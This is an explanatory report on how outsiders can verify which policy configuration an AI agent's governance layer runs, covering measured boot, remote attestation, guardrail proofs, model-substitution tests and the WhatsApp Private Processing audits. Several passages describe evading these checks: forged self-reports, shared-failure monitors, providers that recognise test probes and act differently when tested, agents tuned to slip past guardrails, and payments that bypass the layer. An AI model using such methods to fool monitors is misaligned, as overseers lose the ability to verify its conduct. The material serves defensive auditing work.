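A simplified version of the insurer's server needs two steps. The register starts at $r_0$, a row of zeros. The first code to run, which is part of the machine's firmware, hashes the operating system to get $s$ and submits it, so that

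$$r_1 = H(r_0 \,\|\, s).$$

The operating system then starts. Before it runs the governance layer, it hashes the layer's code together with its settings. Call the result $g_{41}$ if the settings are version 41 and $g_{42}$ if they are version 42. The register becomes one of

$$r_2 = H(r_1 \,\|\, g_{41}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad r_2' = H(r_1 \,\|\, g_{42}).$$

The reinsurer expects $r_2$. If someone has installed version 42 with an edited reporting function, the register already holds $r_2'$ when the first line of that function runs. The altered layer can submit $g_{41}$ as a further measurement, but this produces $H(r_2' \,\|\, g_{41})$, which is a third value and not $r_2$. To get back to $r_2$ it would have to find some $x$ for which

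$$H(r_2' \,\|\, x) = r_2.$$

For SHA-256, the best known method is essentially guessing, which would take about $2^{256}$ attempts. Restarting the machine resets the register to zero, but the firmware and the operating system then take their measurements again before the layer runs.

The machine also keeps an ordinary list of the measurements, because a single final value doesn't show which program changed. A checker can replay the list through the formula and compare the result with the register. If the altered layer removes or replaces its own entry, the result will no longer match the register.

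The false-report argument also applies to the code that measures the layer, since that code could be false too. An altered operating system could submit $g_{41}$ while loading version 42. But the firmware measured the operating system first, so the alteration would show in $r_1$ and in every value after it. The regress ends at the first code to run, which nothing measures. That code and the TPM are the root of trust, and attacks on the hardware are a separate matter. Trusting a small, fixed piece of firmware is still easier to justify than trusting a governance layer that the insurer edits every week, and it comes closer to what Anderson asked for.

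Measured boot can also miss changes to settings, because the register records what the machine loaded at startup and companies often change policies while the system runs. If the insurer's layer loads version 42 without a restart, the register still shows version 41 unless some program measures the new file. If the layer itself does the measuring, the insurer is again relying on a self-report. The insurer should therefore either restart the layer for every policy change or have a more privileged component measure each file before the layer can read it.

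*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a platform for AI agents that uses privilege levels enforced by an AMD processor. A monitor at the highest level handles the system's measured start. The software that enforces policies runs one level below, and the agents run at the lowest level, where they can't write to the memory of the other two. Omega treats agents, models and prompts as untrusted until it has measured them.

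Such a design still relies on assumptions. In Omega, Bodea and colleagues assume that the hardware works correctly, and they exclude physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as timing. They also assume that a component behaves as measured once it has passed its check, and they don't defend against a later compromise. A further step, called remote attestation, is needed to get the register's value to an outsider in a form the insurer can't forge.

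### Monitors that fail with the system they watch

A monitor that runs as a separate program can still miss a configuration error if it gets its reference value from the same source that configures the layer. Suppose the insurer buys a monitor that compares a hash of the layer's rules with a reference value every minute, and one central service sends the rules to the layer and the reference value to the monitor. An employee mistakenly marks version 42 as approved. The layer loads version 42, and the monitor receives $h_{42}$ as the expected hash. The two hashes match, so the mistake goes undetected even though nobody has attacked the system and both programs work as designed.

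Shared credentials let an attacker exploit the same weakness. If one administrator account controls both the layer and the monitor, someone who steals its password can silence the alerts and then change the payment limit. A silent monitor may not worry anyone, so the people who rely on it should treat a missing report as an alarm.

A small amount of sharing can undo most of the benefit of a second check. Suppose that one policy change in 100 goes wrong, and that a fully separate monitor misses one error in 100. Then one change in 10,000 goes wrong unnoticed. Now suppose that a tenth of the errors come from a source that also misleads the monitor every time. The rate of unnoticed errors becomes

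$$0.01 \times (0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.01) = 0.00109,$$

or about 11 in 10,000. Buying a better monitor would barely help, because even a perfect one would leave 10 in 10,000. The insurer would gain far more by giving the monitor its own source for the reference value. These numbers are invented, and a company would struggle to estimate the real ones, but the shared part will dominate whenever the separate monitor is reasonably good.

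Sato's two drafts contain some useful separations. The people who receive audit alerts should not be the people who decide the cases that the agent escalates, since they could otherwise suppress findings about their own decisions. The operator's root key, which certifies the enforcing component's key, must be inaccessible to that component. The continuous self-audit is weaker in this respect because it is a function of the enforcing component. It shares that component's code, key and administrator, so an attacker who takes over the component also takes over the audit.

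A common supplier can also be a shared point of failure. Anderson objected that customers who left maintenance to the manufacturer could not guarantee that nobody had inserted a trap-door, and wanted vetted staff to write the security functions in a controlled environment. Few insurers could do that, but they can at least ask whether one company supplies and updates both the layer and its monitor. If so, a single bad update or dishonest engineer could disable both at once.

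## How can an outsider establish which configuration is running?

If the insurer's server has hardware that can measure the governance layer and sign the result, the reinsurer can get evidence of which policy version is loaded, and the insurer has no practical way to forge that evidence. Without access to such hardware, the reinsurer can only send requests and study the answers. This can expose a wrong setting, but it may take many requests, and it fails if the system detects that it is being tested.

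### Remote attestation, step by step

In remote attestation, hardware signs a measurement of a machine for a checker somewhere else. Measured boot supplies the measurement of the software. To cover the payment limit as well, the insurer and the reinsurer could proceed as follows:

1. They agree on what the configuration includes, such as the payment rule, the engine's mode and the exceptions. A program writes all of it to one file in a standard form, because otherwise a stray space would change the hash. Sato's rules for JSON, a common file format, sort the field names, remove unneeded spaces and fix the character encoding. They don't fix how to write numbers, so 500 and 500.0 could still produce different hashes.
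2. The program hashes the file for version 41 to get $h_{41}$. The reinsurer keeps this as a reference value, together with $c$, the measurement of the approved governance software.
3. The insurer's server starts, and the hardware records the measurement of the governance software. That software hashes the policy file it loads and passes the hash to the hardware.
4. The reinsurer's verifier generates a random number $n$ and sends it to the server. A number that serves only once in this way is a nonce.
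5. The hardware signs the three values together, $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_k(c, h_{41}, n)$. The private key $k$ never leaves the hardware, and a certificate from the manufacturer vouches for it.
6. The verifier checks the certificate and the signature, then compares each of the three values with the one it expects.
7. The verifier issues a result, for example that the server had version 41 loaded in ENFORCE mode at 9:02 on 7 October. The reinsurer uses the result to decide whether its cover continues.

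If an employee of the insurer loads version 42 and tries to hide it by editing the governance software, the software's measurement changes from $c$ to some other value $c'$.

| What the employee does | What reaches the verifier | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Loads version 42 and changes nothing else | $c,\ h_{42},\ n$ | The policy hash |
| Also edits the reporting function to return $h_{41}$ | $c',\ h_{41},\ n$ | The software measurement |
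| Sends evidence recorded last week, under version 41 | $c,\ h_{41}$ and last week's nonce | The nonce |
| Replaces $h_{42}$ with $h_{41}$ after the hardware has signed | $c,\ h_{41},\ n$ | The signature |

The one-line edit that defeated the self-report no longer works, because it changes $c$. The reinsurer still has to trust the hardware, the manufacturer's certificate and the approved software, which must hash the file it actually applies. An outside reviewer can examine that software once, and the review remains valid until $c$ changes, even if the insurer edits its policy every week.

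The nonce proves only that the hardware signed after the verifier chose the number. If the insurer knows that the reinsurer checks at nine every morning, it can load version 41 just before the check and version 42 just after. Checking at random times makes this harder. A TPM can also help, because its register accumulates measurements and its signed report includes a count of restarts. Switching versions then leaves a trace, provided every policy file's measurement goes into the register.

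### A manifest of policy hashes

Standard attestation formats contain little information about governance settings. The latest version of Sato's draft on kernel identity, from 7 September 2026, is an attempt to fill this gap. Its signed manifest lists every loaded set of policies by identifier, version number and SHA-256 hash, so the insurer's entry might read "claims payments, 41, $h_{41}$". Another hash covers all the policies together for quick comparison. The manifest also includes the version of the enforcing software, the time of issue, a field indicating whether the signing key is in secure hardware, and the address of a public policy disclosure that must contain the same overall hash.

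The draft's rule about new policies requires a component moving to version 42 to commit the policy, then sign and publish a manifest containing $h_{42}$, before it decides the next claim. Each log entry refers to the policy set that applied, so an investigator can match the 1,800-dollar claim to a manifest and its hashes.

The manifest has no field for a nonce, but it carries a timestamp with a recommended maximum age of 24 hours. If the insurer broke the rule by loading version 42 at ten in the morning without issuing a new manifest, the nine o'clock manifest would look current until the next day. The manifest also has no field for a hash of the enforcing software, only a version number. Sato expects the underlying hardware to measure that software, but a checker who receives only the manifest doesn't get the measurement, and without it the manifest's hashes are only a self-report.

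Like the draft on audit records, this one is a single author's proposal without formal standing, and it expires on 7 March 2027 unless the author replaces it. Versions 03 to 05 omitted several manifest fields, including the separate policy hashes, despite a statement in the text that the earlier list was carried forward in full. Sato restored the fields in version 06.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built and tested a system that attests an AI agent's guardrail. It addresses the risk that a developer advertises a guardrail but skips or misconfigures it. Users can't check this by inspecting the agent, because developers want to keep its prompts and code private.

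The system puts a public program, called the wrapper, between the agent and everyone else. The wrapper contains the guardrail and its settings, and it handles all inputs, outputs and tool calls. The wrapper runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that shields code from the machine's operator and can sign a measurement of that code. The TEE measures the wrapper when it loads. The developer then adds the private agent, which the TEE doesn't measure.

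When a user sends an input $x$, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and produces a response $r$. The TEE then signs a document containing the wrapper's measurement $m$ and the value

$$d = \mathrm{Hash}(x, r).$$

The user can compute the expected code measurement $m$ from the wrapper's public source code, hash the exchange and compare the result with $d$, and verify the signature using the certificate published by the provider of the trusted execution environment (TEE). These checks do not reveal the agent's prompts.

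The hash $d$ ties the proof to one exchange, but the user doesn't supply a nonce, so an old proof would pass again for the same question and answer. Jin and colleagues also built a version that lets a chatbot offer proofs during a conversation, but its hash covers only the response. A proof for "Yes, that is safe" would therefore also be valid for a different question.

The experiments used Nitro Enclaves, the TEE that AWS offers on its servers, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Users have to trust AWS to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys. Jin and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that the developer already relies on AWS, so nobody has to trust an additional auditor. The reinsurer would benefit because the evidence would come from the insurer's cloud provider rather than from the insurer.

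One of the two guardrails was Llama Guard 3, a classifier that rates text as safe or unsafe. It ran outside the TEE, and the wrapper reached it through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to companies that host models. The proof therefore shows that the wrapper sent the text out for checking and acted on the reply, but not which model replied. Jin and colleagues leave whoever checks the proof to decide whether to trust such outside services.

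The simulated tampering was fairly simple. The researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a random byte of the signed document 100 times and the response 100 times. Verification caught every change. This is good evidence that the researchers implemented the checks correctly, but hashes and signatures should catch such changes by design. The simulations didn't include an attack on the trusted execution environment (TEE) itself.

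Running inside the TEE made the guardrails and the agent 25% to 38% slower. Llama Guard's check took an average of 547 milliseconds inside the TEE and 421 outside, and the agent's response in the same test took 2.8 seconds inside and 2.1 outside. Individual times varied a lot, so the percentages are rough. Signing a proof added about 100 milliseconds, and checking one took about 5. These delays seem tolerable for a chatbot, and an insurance claimant would hardly notice them.

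The price difference looks much worse, partly because the two servers are very different sizes. The server with the TEE, an AWS m5.xlarge, has 16 gigabytes of memory and costs $0.192 an hour. The ordinary one, a t3.micro, has one gigabyte and costs $0.0104, so the price differs by a factor of about 18.5. The method does need some of the extra memory, because the TEE has to hold a whole small operating system in memory. But a company that already runs its governance layer on a large server would pay much less than 18.5 times as much.

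A guardrail can also run on every message, with a valid proof each time, and still miss much of the unsafe content. On the researchers' test data, Llama Guard found 54% of the unsafe content, and 59% of what it flagged was unsafe, for an F1 score of 0.56. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and design an agent to get past it. If the private agent can run commands inside the TEE, it might bypass the wrapper too. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the agent to prompts that can't execute code, and warn against interpreting or advertising their proof as a proof of safety.

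### Enforcing the policy outside the agent

Evidence about a policy is more useful if the agent can't bypass the policy. In Omega, the platform by Bodea and colleagues, agents have no network access of their own. They have to send every call to a tool or another agent through the orchestrator, separate software that checks the call against the policy and forwards or rejects it.

Omega's policies can restrict which tools an agent may use, what values it may pass to them and how many calls it may make, and can require the user's permission for a call. The insurer could cap single payments at 500 dollars and limit the number of payments. The limit on number would stop a series of 490-dollar payments if it applied across claims.

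Omega also addresses a gap in the basic procedure, which would let the insurer attest one server and process claims on another. The user sends a nonce, and the signed report includes it along with a hash of a newly generated public key. The user then sets up encryption with the machine that produced the report, using that key, so a different machine can't read the requests.

For each task, the user sends another nonce and a policy. The resulting report covers the model, the agent's code, the policies, the input and the result, so it would give the reinsurer evidence about a single claim. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6, but Omega can store and reuse these measurements. Attesting the input and output then adds about 0.2 seconds per task. Omega also logs every policy decision in a form that exposes later changes, and returns the relevant entries with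 the result.

Bodea and colleagues checked their protocol with a program that searches for logical flaws, and confirmed that only a genuine Omega system can produce a valid report, assuming the hardware's own attestation works. Their prototype lacked the hardware privilege levels meant to keep agents away from the policy engine, and they evaluated it without measured boot. They estimate that the missing privilege levels would slow the system very little, but they haven't shown the complete design in operation.

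*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) goes further and takes away the agent's power to carry out high-risk actions. The agent declares the action it proposes, and a central hub issues a random identifier and lists the evidence required. The agent then collects signed statements from independent sources. In one example, releasing software requires statements that the tests passed, that two people approved the code and that a scan found no serious vulnerabilities. Each statement includes the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't reuse it for another action. The hub checks the signatures, applies a fixed rule and logs the decision with its evidence.

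Because the rule always gives the same result for the same facts, an outsider can rerun old decisions. If the log contains an 1,800-dollar payment without a handler's approval, applying version 41 to the recorded facts gives "refer to a handler", and the mismatch shows that version 41 didn't govern that payment. The two versions give different results only for claims above 500 dollars and up to 5,000, so rerunning a 300-dollar claim, which both allow, can't show which version was running.

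The hub can't check whether a signed statement is true. Salfeld-Nebgen has published only a proof of concept, and says collecting so many statements may be excessive for routine actions.

### Probing without access

All of these designs require the insurer's cooperation. A reinsurer without it can still submit claims as a customer would and see what happens.

Suppose the insurer runs its governance layer on 100 servers and has just gone back from version 42 to version 41, but one server missed the change. One claim in 100 then goes to a server with the wrong limit. The reinsurer submits test claims for 1,800 dollars, and each has a 1% chance of reaching that server. If a share $p$ of requests meets the wrong setting, the chance that $n$ random probes all miss it is

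$$(1 - p)^n.$$

If the fault affects a fraction $p = 0.01$ of requests, the chance that $n = 300$ probes all miss it is $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$, or about 5%. To keep the chance of a miss at 5% for rarer faults, the reinsurer needs roughly $3/p$ probes, or about 3,000 if the fault affects one request in 1,000 and about 30,000 if it affects one in 10,000.

The formula assumes that the probes reach the servers at random. If the insurer's system sends every request from one customer to the same server, then 300 probes from one account may test just that server. Every probe must also be able to reveal the fault. If only one test claim in five is for an amount between 500 and 5,000 dollars, the chance of missing the fault with 300 probes rises to

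$$(1 - 0.01 \times 0.2)^{300} \approx 0.55.$$

Knowing which setting might be wrong therefore helps a great deal. If the reinsurer suspects that every server has version 42, a single claim for 1,800 dollars will probably confirm or rule that out. Random probing is more useful for faults that nobody has thought of or that affect only part of the system.

### Detecting a substituted model

A payment rule gives a definite answer, so one wrong payment proves that something failed. But many governance settings affect a language model's output, which varies from one request to the next, so an outsider needs statistics to check them. Researchers have closely studied one such setting, the choice of model. A company that sells access to a large model can save money by secretly answering some requests with a cheaper one.

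Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to catch this in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* Asking the model what it is works poorly. Models often name their family correctly, but they gave reliable answers about their size or precision less than 5% of the time, and a provider can instruct a model to claim another name. In earlier work, classifiers trained to recognise a model's style could tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy. When Cai and colleagues used such classifiers to distinguish a model from a compressed copy of itself, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

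Cai and colleagues also compared large samples of text from the provider with text from a trusted copy of the model. For the smaller models, this test's detection rate for compression was usually below 20%. An outsider can do better if the provider reveals the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, but many providers reveal few or none. The paper therefore points to trusted execution environments (TEEs) as a possible solution, but these again require the provider's cooperation.

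Later tests reportedly perform better. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes using a trusted copy of the model to generate many answers to each prompt, then finding where the provider's answer ranks among them. If the provider runs the same model in the same way, every rank should be equally likely.

However, honest providers don't all run a model in the same way. They choose different temperatures, which control how random the output is, and some add their own system prompts. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to allow for such differences. They run the claimed model themselves and calculate how surprising each word of the provider's response would be to that model. For a response of $L$ words or word fragments, the score is

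$$z = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L}(s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sigma_t^2}},$$

where $s_t$ is the surprise at position $t$ (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what appeared there), $H_t$ is the surprise to expect on average, and $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance. The test picks the one temperature that brings the scores of the whole batch as close to zero as possible, then counts the responses that still score above 3. It flags the provider if the count exceeds what honest set-ups produce, which in these experiments meant more than 5 to 8 responses out of 200.

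When a provider swapped the model in 10% of its answers, the test caught it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and request type. For the 26 providers the researchers classed as honest, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees. Mei and colleagues also ran the rank-based test and an older one, both with the same allowance for honest differences, and neither detected 10% substitution at all. But they adapted the rival tests themselves, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

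Even the new test detected the substitution at most 7% of the time when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform, and the responses were long. This was true even with a quarter of 400 answers swapped. The test also requires a copy of the model, so it can't check models whose developers keep them private.

*KBF* (2026) describes a test that compares a reseller with the model developer's official service, so the auditor doesn't need a copy of the model. It caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved the reseller money and raised no false alarm in 16 honest cases. But 16 is a small sample, and a test with a 17% false-alarm rate would still raise no alarm in 16 honest cases about 5% of the time.

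These tests have a more basic limitation for checking a governance configuration, because their designers want them to ignore most settings. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) treats this as a requirement. Its test estimated a substitution level of 0.53 when the provider changed the model but only 0.04 when it slightly changed the temperature, and it flagged the temperature change in just 8% of audits. That is sensible for catching reseller fraud, but it gives little help to a regulator who needs to know whether someone changed a prompt or a threshold. *API-TAIL* did flag a provider that openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, but the alarm doesn't show whether the cause is a different prompt or a different model.

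### Volkswagen's defeat device

Probing also assumes that the system treats a probe like any other request. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that broke this assumption. The US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation from September 2015 describes how the software used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect official emissions tests. The car ran its full emission controls during a test but reduced them on the road, where it emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

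The laboratory measurements of Volkswagen's emissions were accurate, and more of them would not have shown that the cars polluted more on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads. Regulators then ran their own tests, and Volkswagen admitted in 2015 to using a defeat device.

A provider of AI models could do the same. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that keeps a list of well-known test questions, answers those with the genuine model and sends everything else to the cheaper one. It could also substitute the cheaper model less often whenever a customer repeats a prompt. If such a system recognises all of the reinsurer's probes, no number of them will reveal the fault. If it recognises 90%, only 30 of 300 probes are treated as ordinary requests, and the chance of missing a fault that affects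 1% of requests rises from 5% to 74%.

Probes should therefore resemble ordinary traffic in their wording, timing and source. Mei and colleagues draw many of their prompts from real conversations and send each one only once. Probes are harder to disguise at an insurer, where a test claim needs a policyholder, a policy and plausible documents. Three hundred claims for 1,800 dollars from new accounts in one afternoon would be easy to recognise as a test.

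The reinsurer can avoid the problem by checking real claims afterwards, much as the researchers measured cars in ordinary use. It could draw 300 of last month's claims at random, or take every payment above 500 dollars from the bank's ledger, and look for the handler's approval. The insurer decided those claims before anyone selected them, so it could not give them special treatment. But the insurer may still have time to add a missing approval before the reinsurer asks for the records.

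## What can a valid attestation fail to show?

A valid attestation shows that a genuine hardware key signed a particular measurement. In 2025 two security companies examined a large AI system that relies on attestation, and both found ways for the measurement to match while the machine did something its users had not agreed to.

The system belongs to WhatsApp, which encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, cannot read them. This makes it hard to offer AI summaries of unread messages, because the model runs on Meta's servers. Meta's solution, Private Processing, runs the model inside trusted execution environments (TEEs). The user's phone, which is both verifier and relying party, checks the server's attestation and sends no messages if the check fails. The design has to be secure even against Meta's own engineers, much as the reinsurer's check has to be secure against the insurer.

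### Four faults in WhatsApp's Private Processing

Meta hired Trail of Bits, a security company, to review the system before launch. Six consultants with full access to the source code did most of the work in February 2025. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 issues, eight of high severity. The reviewers found no sign that Meta could read messages during processing, but several of the issues would have let an insider run altered software or impersonate a protected server and still pass the phone's checks. Trail of Bits later published four lessons from the review in a blog post, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*.

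A valid attestation doesn't cover settings loaded after the measurement. Meta's protected machine loaded some configuration files this way from its host, the ordinary computer it runs on. An insider could have used one of these files to make the machine run code of his choice. Meta now accepts only a fixed list of settings from that file and restricts the length and characters of each value. Trail of Bits advises developers to measure every input or treat it as potentially hostile. For a payment limit, only measuring helps, because a format check would accept both 500 and 5,000.

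The host also supplies tables that describe the hardware to the operating system, and the measurement left these out too. A malicious host could have described a fictitious device with access to the machine's memory. Meta changed the start-up software so that the measurement now includes a hash of the expected tables.

The fault with patch levels is the same false-report problem, this time in the firmware that signs the attestation. This firmware runs on a small security processor inside AMD's processors. AMD patches it when someone finds a flaw, so the phone has to check which patch level the server has. The phone took that number from the attestation report, but compromised old firmware could have reported the latest patch level.

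AMD's signing keys are better evidence of the firmware's patch level than the number in the report. The security processor derives a separate key for each patch level, and firmware at level $v$ can derive the keys for level $v$ and below but not for higher levels. A signature with the key for level 7 therefore shows that the firmware is at level 7 or above, whatever number the report contains. AMD's certificate states each key's level, and WhatsApp now compares that level with the one in the report.

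Finally, the phone's check did not require a nonce. An attacker who broke into a protected machine once could have copied its key and attestation and used them indefinitely on another computer. Meta now includes a random value from the phone's connection in every attestation report.

### A hash that ignored file names

A less severe issue bears more directly on governance settings. Meta keeps the model's prompts in a folder and publishes one hash for the whole folder. To compute it, a program hashes the contents of each file, puts the results in order of file name and hashes them together:

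$$h = H(H(f_1) \,\|\, H(f_2))$$

The file names determine the order of the contents but aren't included in the hash. Suppose the insurer used this method for a folder in which `agent_limit` contains 500 and `handler_limit` contains 5,000. Someone could rename the files so that `agent_backup` contains 500 and `agent_limit` contains 5,000. The contents and their order stay the same, so the hash does too, but the agent's limit is now 5,000 dollars.

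Hess and colleagues rated this issue low and recommended hashing the folder as a single package that preserves the names. Meta left the issue unresolved, replying that the folders cannot introduce unmeasured code and that its code review and access controls make the attack less feasible. The point about code reasonably answers the attack in the report, which relied on a malicious file, but it doesn't address a payment limit, which isn't code.

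### What stayed open

Meta resolved 16 of the 28 issues, partly resolved four and left eight unresolved. Eight of the 28 were high-severity, and Meta only partly resolved two of those, although according to the opening of the Trail of Bits post it has patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. One of the two concerns the identity of the processors. The other is that outsiders can't reproduce the software image, the complete package of operating system and programs that the protected machine runs.

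A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same image, bit for bit, and so the same hash. If a build isn't reproducible, a researcher can confirm which image a server runs but has to search the compiled programs for hidden changes. WhatsApp's image combined a customised Linux system, public software packages and Meta's own compiled programs. Hess and colleagues note that one altered instruction could be enough for a backdoor. They believed that a single engineer could have added malicious code to the version they first reviewed, and that even Meta's security staff would be very unlikely to discover it.

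Meta has since tied every program in the image to recorded source code or a recorded checksum, and has moved its model software to an open-source project. These changes mainly help Meta check its own images. An outsider still can't reproduce the published hash from the source code.

In its white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (June 2025, revised 2026), Meta promises eligible researchers access to the software images but keeps the models and system prompts private. It publishes hashes of the models and prompts, and of the thresholds for its integrity checks. An outsider can therefore confirm that a prompt is the one Meta registered without learning what it instructs the model to do.

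### A second review of the same system

NCC Group, another security company, spent 115 person-days assessing the same system in the first half of 2025. Its *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, left one for planned development and accepted the risk of the other four.

The teams found several of the same faults but disagreed about their importance. Both noticed that phones would accept an old software image indefinitely, even after someone had found a flaw in it. NCC Group rated this a medium risk and listed it among its three most notable findings, while Trail of Bits classed it as informational. Trail of Bits rated the missing check on patch levels as high severity, but NCC Group did not include it in those three.

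Each team also found problems the other apparently missed. heise online's *Writing Help* reports that NCC Group found unnecessary network connections that a compromised host could have used to extract data, while Trail of Bits found the unmeasured settings and the lack of checks on the graphics processors. The code was changing during both reviews, which may explain some of the differences. Still, a third team would probably have found more, so the reinsurer shouldn't treat one favourable review of the insurer's system as conclusive.

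### Changes between the check and the use

The insurer's server could attest version 41 at 9:00, load version 42 at 9:05 and pay a $1,800 claim at 9:06. Engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use.

Repeated attestation narrows the gap. If the reinsurer checks once an hour and the wrong version is loaded for six minutes at a random time, the chance of catching it is 6/60, or 10%. If the same thing happens once a day for 30 days, the chance of catching it at least once is

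$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96.$$

Hourly checks are therefore fairly good at detecting repeated switching but poor at detecting a single switch. Checking every minute would catch the six-minute switch but could miss one lasting a few seconds, which is long enough to make a fraudulent payment.

Private Processing attests every new connection. According to Meta, software in the protected machine creates a new key pair each time and sends the phone a signed report covering the machine's software and the prompts and other files it has loaded. Meta also avoids updating the software on a running machine by starting new machines with the new version, redirecting traffic to them and shutting down the old ones. An insurer could introduce version 42 the same way, so that no server would run both the old and new versions.

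A short gap remains because the machine's state could change after the connection opens. An attacker might also exploit a flaw in a running program without changing the start-up measurement. When Meta was planning to put its applications in containers, which are partly isolated areas within the protected machine, Hess and colleagues warned that an application could escape its container and make the machine report false measurements of that application. Meta has since adopted containers, and the evidence about their contents is reliable only if the software it depends on stays intact.

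The insurer can shrink the gap further by attesting each decision. For each claim, the governance layer would copy the policy into protected memory, hash that copy, use the same copy to decide, and put the hash in the signed record. Nobody could then swap the file between the check and the decision without first compromising the layer. The per-response proofs of Jin and colleagues and the per-task reports in Omega are steps in this direction.

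A valid signature on an unaltered version does not show that the version is still approved. If the insurer withdraws version 42 after a run of fraud, the old signature approving it remains valid. Meta handles this with expiry dates and a revocation list, which it publishes every three hours with a signature that lasts 24 hours. A host that withheld newer lists could apparently keep a revoked image in service for up to a day.

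### Physical attacks on the hardware

All of this evidence depends on keys inside a chip. Anyone who holds an extracted attestation key can sign a valid attestation for software that isn't running. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, named Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that need only cheap equipment and physical access to a server. WireTap recovered an attestation key from an Intel server. TEE.fail recovered attestation keys from newer Intel machines and other secret keys from AMD machines. Battering RAM broke the memory protection of both makers' processors with a device that cost about 50 dollars.

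Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. This matches their published designs, but buyers may not have noticed the exclusion. Hess and colleagues had already warned Meta that AMD's technology doesn't protect against all active physical attacks. They also noted that keys from some compromised AMD chips were freely available online and that AMD still issued certificates for those chips. Bakos Lang and colleagues add that the certificates last seven years and that AMD cannot revoke them for individual chips.

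A valid signature shows only that someone had the key of a genuine chip. The chip may be anywhere, and its key may have been copied. If the insurer keeps the server in its own building, it has both a motive to cheat and physical access, so attestation is weak evidence against deliberate fraud. Renting the server from a cloud provider helps only if the reinsurer also checks which chip signed. Otherwise, the insurer could buy a similar processor, extract its key and use it to sign false reports. Attestation is still good evidence that settings weren't changed by accident, or by employees who can't get at the hardware or an extracted key.

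WhatsApp's app originally accepted a valid attestation from any suitable AMD chip in the world, a problem Meta has only partly resolved. Meta now records the identity of each machine it enrols and publishes hashes of the chips' certificates, but outsiders can't confirm that those chips are intact and in Meta's possession. Hess and colleagues recommended locked enclosures, tamper-evident seals and a documented chain of custody, with outside inspectors to check them. NCC Group considered physical attacks improbable so long as the app verifies that Meta owns the device, but it reached that view before the autumn 2025 attacks made this kind of attack look much cheaper.

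### Requests that bypass the attested layer

The insurer's governance layer may be working correctly while a payment goes out by another route. An old program that pays claims in batches might still have the password to the claims account, or a developer might have connected a second agent directly to the payment service. An attestation of the layer won't reveal either route, because neither passes through the layer.

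A valid attestation can also fail to show that the right components are connected correctly. In Private Processing, a coordinating program sends each summary to a separate model, the Output Guard, which checks whether it meets Meta's standards. Hess and colleagues found that someone could have redirected this request to the model that writes the summaries. The coordinating program would have accepted the machine running that model because it was genuine and its attestation was valid. Meta's first repair limited connections to a set of trusted machine types but didn't require the right type for each request. Meta now describes rules that identify each machine's type and specify which other types it may connect to.

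The insurer can close off other routes by having the bank accept only payment instructions signed with a key that the attested layer alone holds. The hardware would release the key only to software with the approved measurement. The bank would then refuse any payment request from the old batch program. The reinsurer would still need to see the bank's rules, since the insurer might have left an exception in place.

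It can also compare the ledger with the layer's signed decisions. If the bank made 1,040 claim payments in a month and the layer approved 1,000, at least 40 bypassed the layer. This comparison detects a bypass only after the money has gone, but it works without knowing how the payments got around the layer.

### The right policy and a good policy

A matching hash identifies the policy but doesn't show the reinsurer whether the policy is any good. If the insurer approved a limit of 50,000 dollars by mistake, every server would correctly attest to that limit. Jin and colleagues' guardrail had valid proofs but still missed nearly half of the unsafe content. In the WhatsApp case, NCC Group's consultants provided the evidence about quality by reading the prompts and judging them fit for their tasks.

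In the mid-2000s, researchers in trusted computing proposed property attestation, which is meant to show that a configuration has a useful property rather than just a particular hash. For example, an evaluator examines version 41 and signs a certificate saying that the policy with this hash never allows an unapproved payment above 500 dollars. The reinsurer then accepts any version with such a certificate. The insurer can correct a spelling mistake or reorganise its rules without negotiating a new reference value, and it can keep the text private. But the reinsurer must trust the evaluator, and the certificate covers only the property it names.

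For written rules, a program can do much of the evaluator's work. The property for version 41 is that for every claim $q$,

$$\mathrm{permit}(q) \wedge \mathrm{amount}(q) > 500 \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{approved}(q).$$

A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, can look for a claim that breaks this statement. For version 41, it can prove that no such claim exists, which no number of test claims could do. For version 42, it would return a counterexample, such as an unapproved claim for 501 dollars. It can also list what changed between the versions: unapproved claims above 500 dollars and up to 5,000 no longer go to a handler. This would be far more informative to a manager than two different hashes. AWS designed Cedar, the language of its policy engine, to support this kind of analysis.

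The solver checks only the properties that someone thought to write down. Ten payments of 490 dollars to one fraudster satisfy the statement above. If the insurer adds a property that limits the daily total per claimant, version 41 fails it, because the rule applies to each claim separately. The method also doesn't extend easily to guardrail classifiers, because nobody can write "harmful text" as a short formula. Nor does the proof show whether 500 dollars is a sensible limit, which the insurer has to judge from its loss figures.

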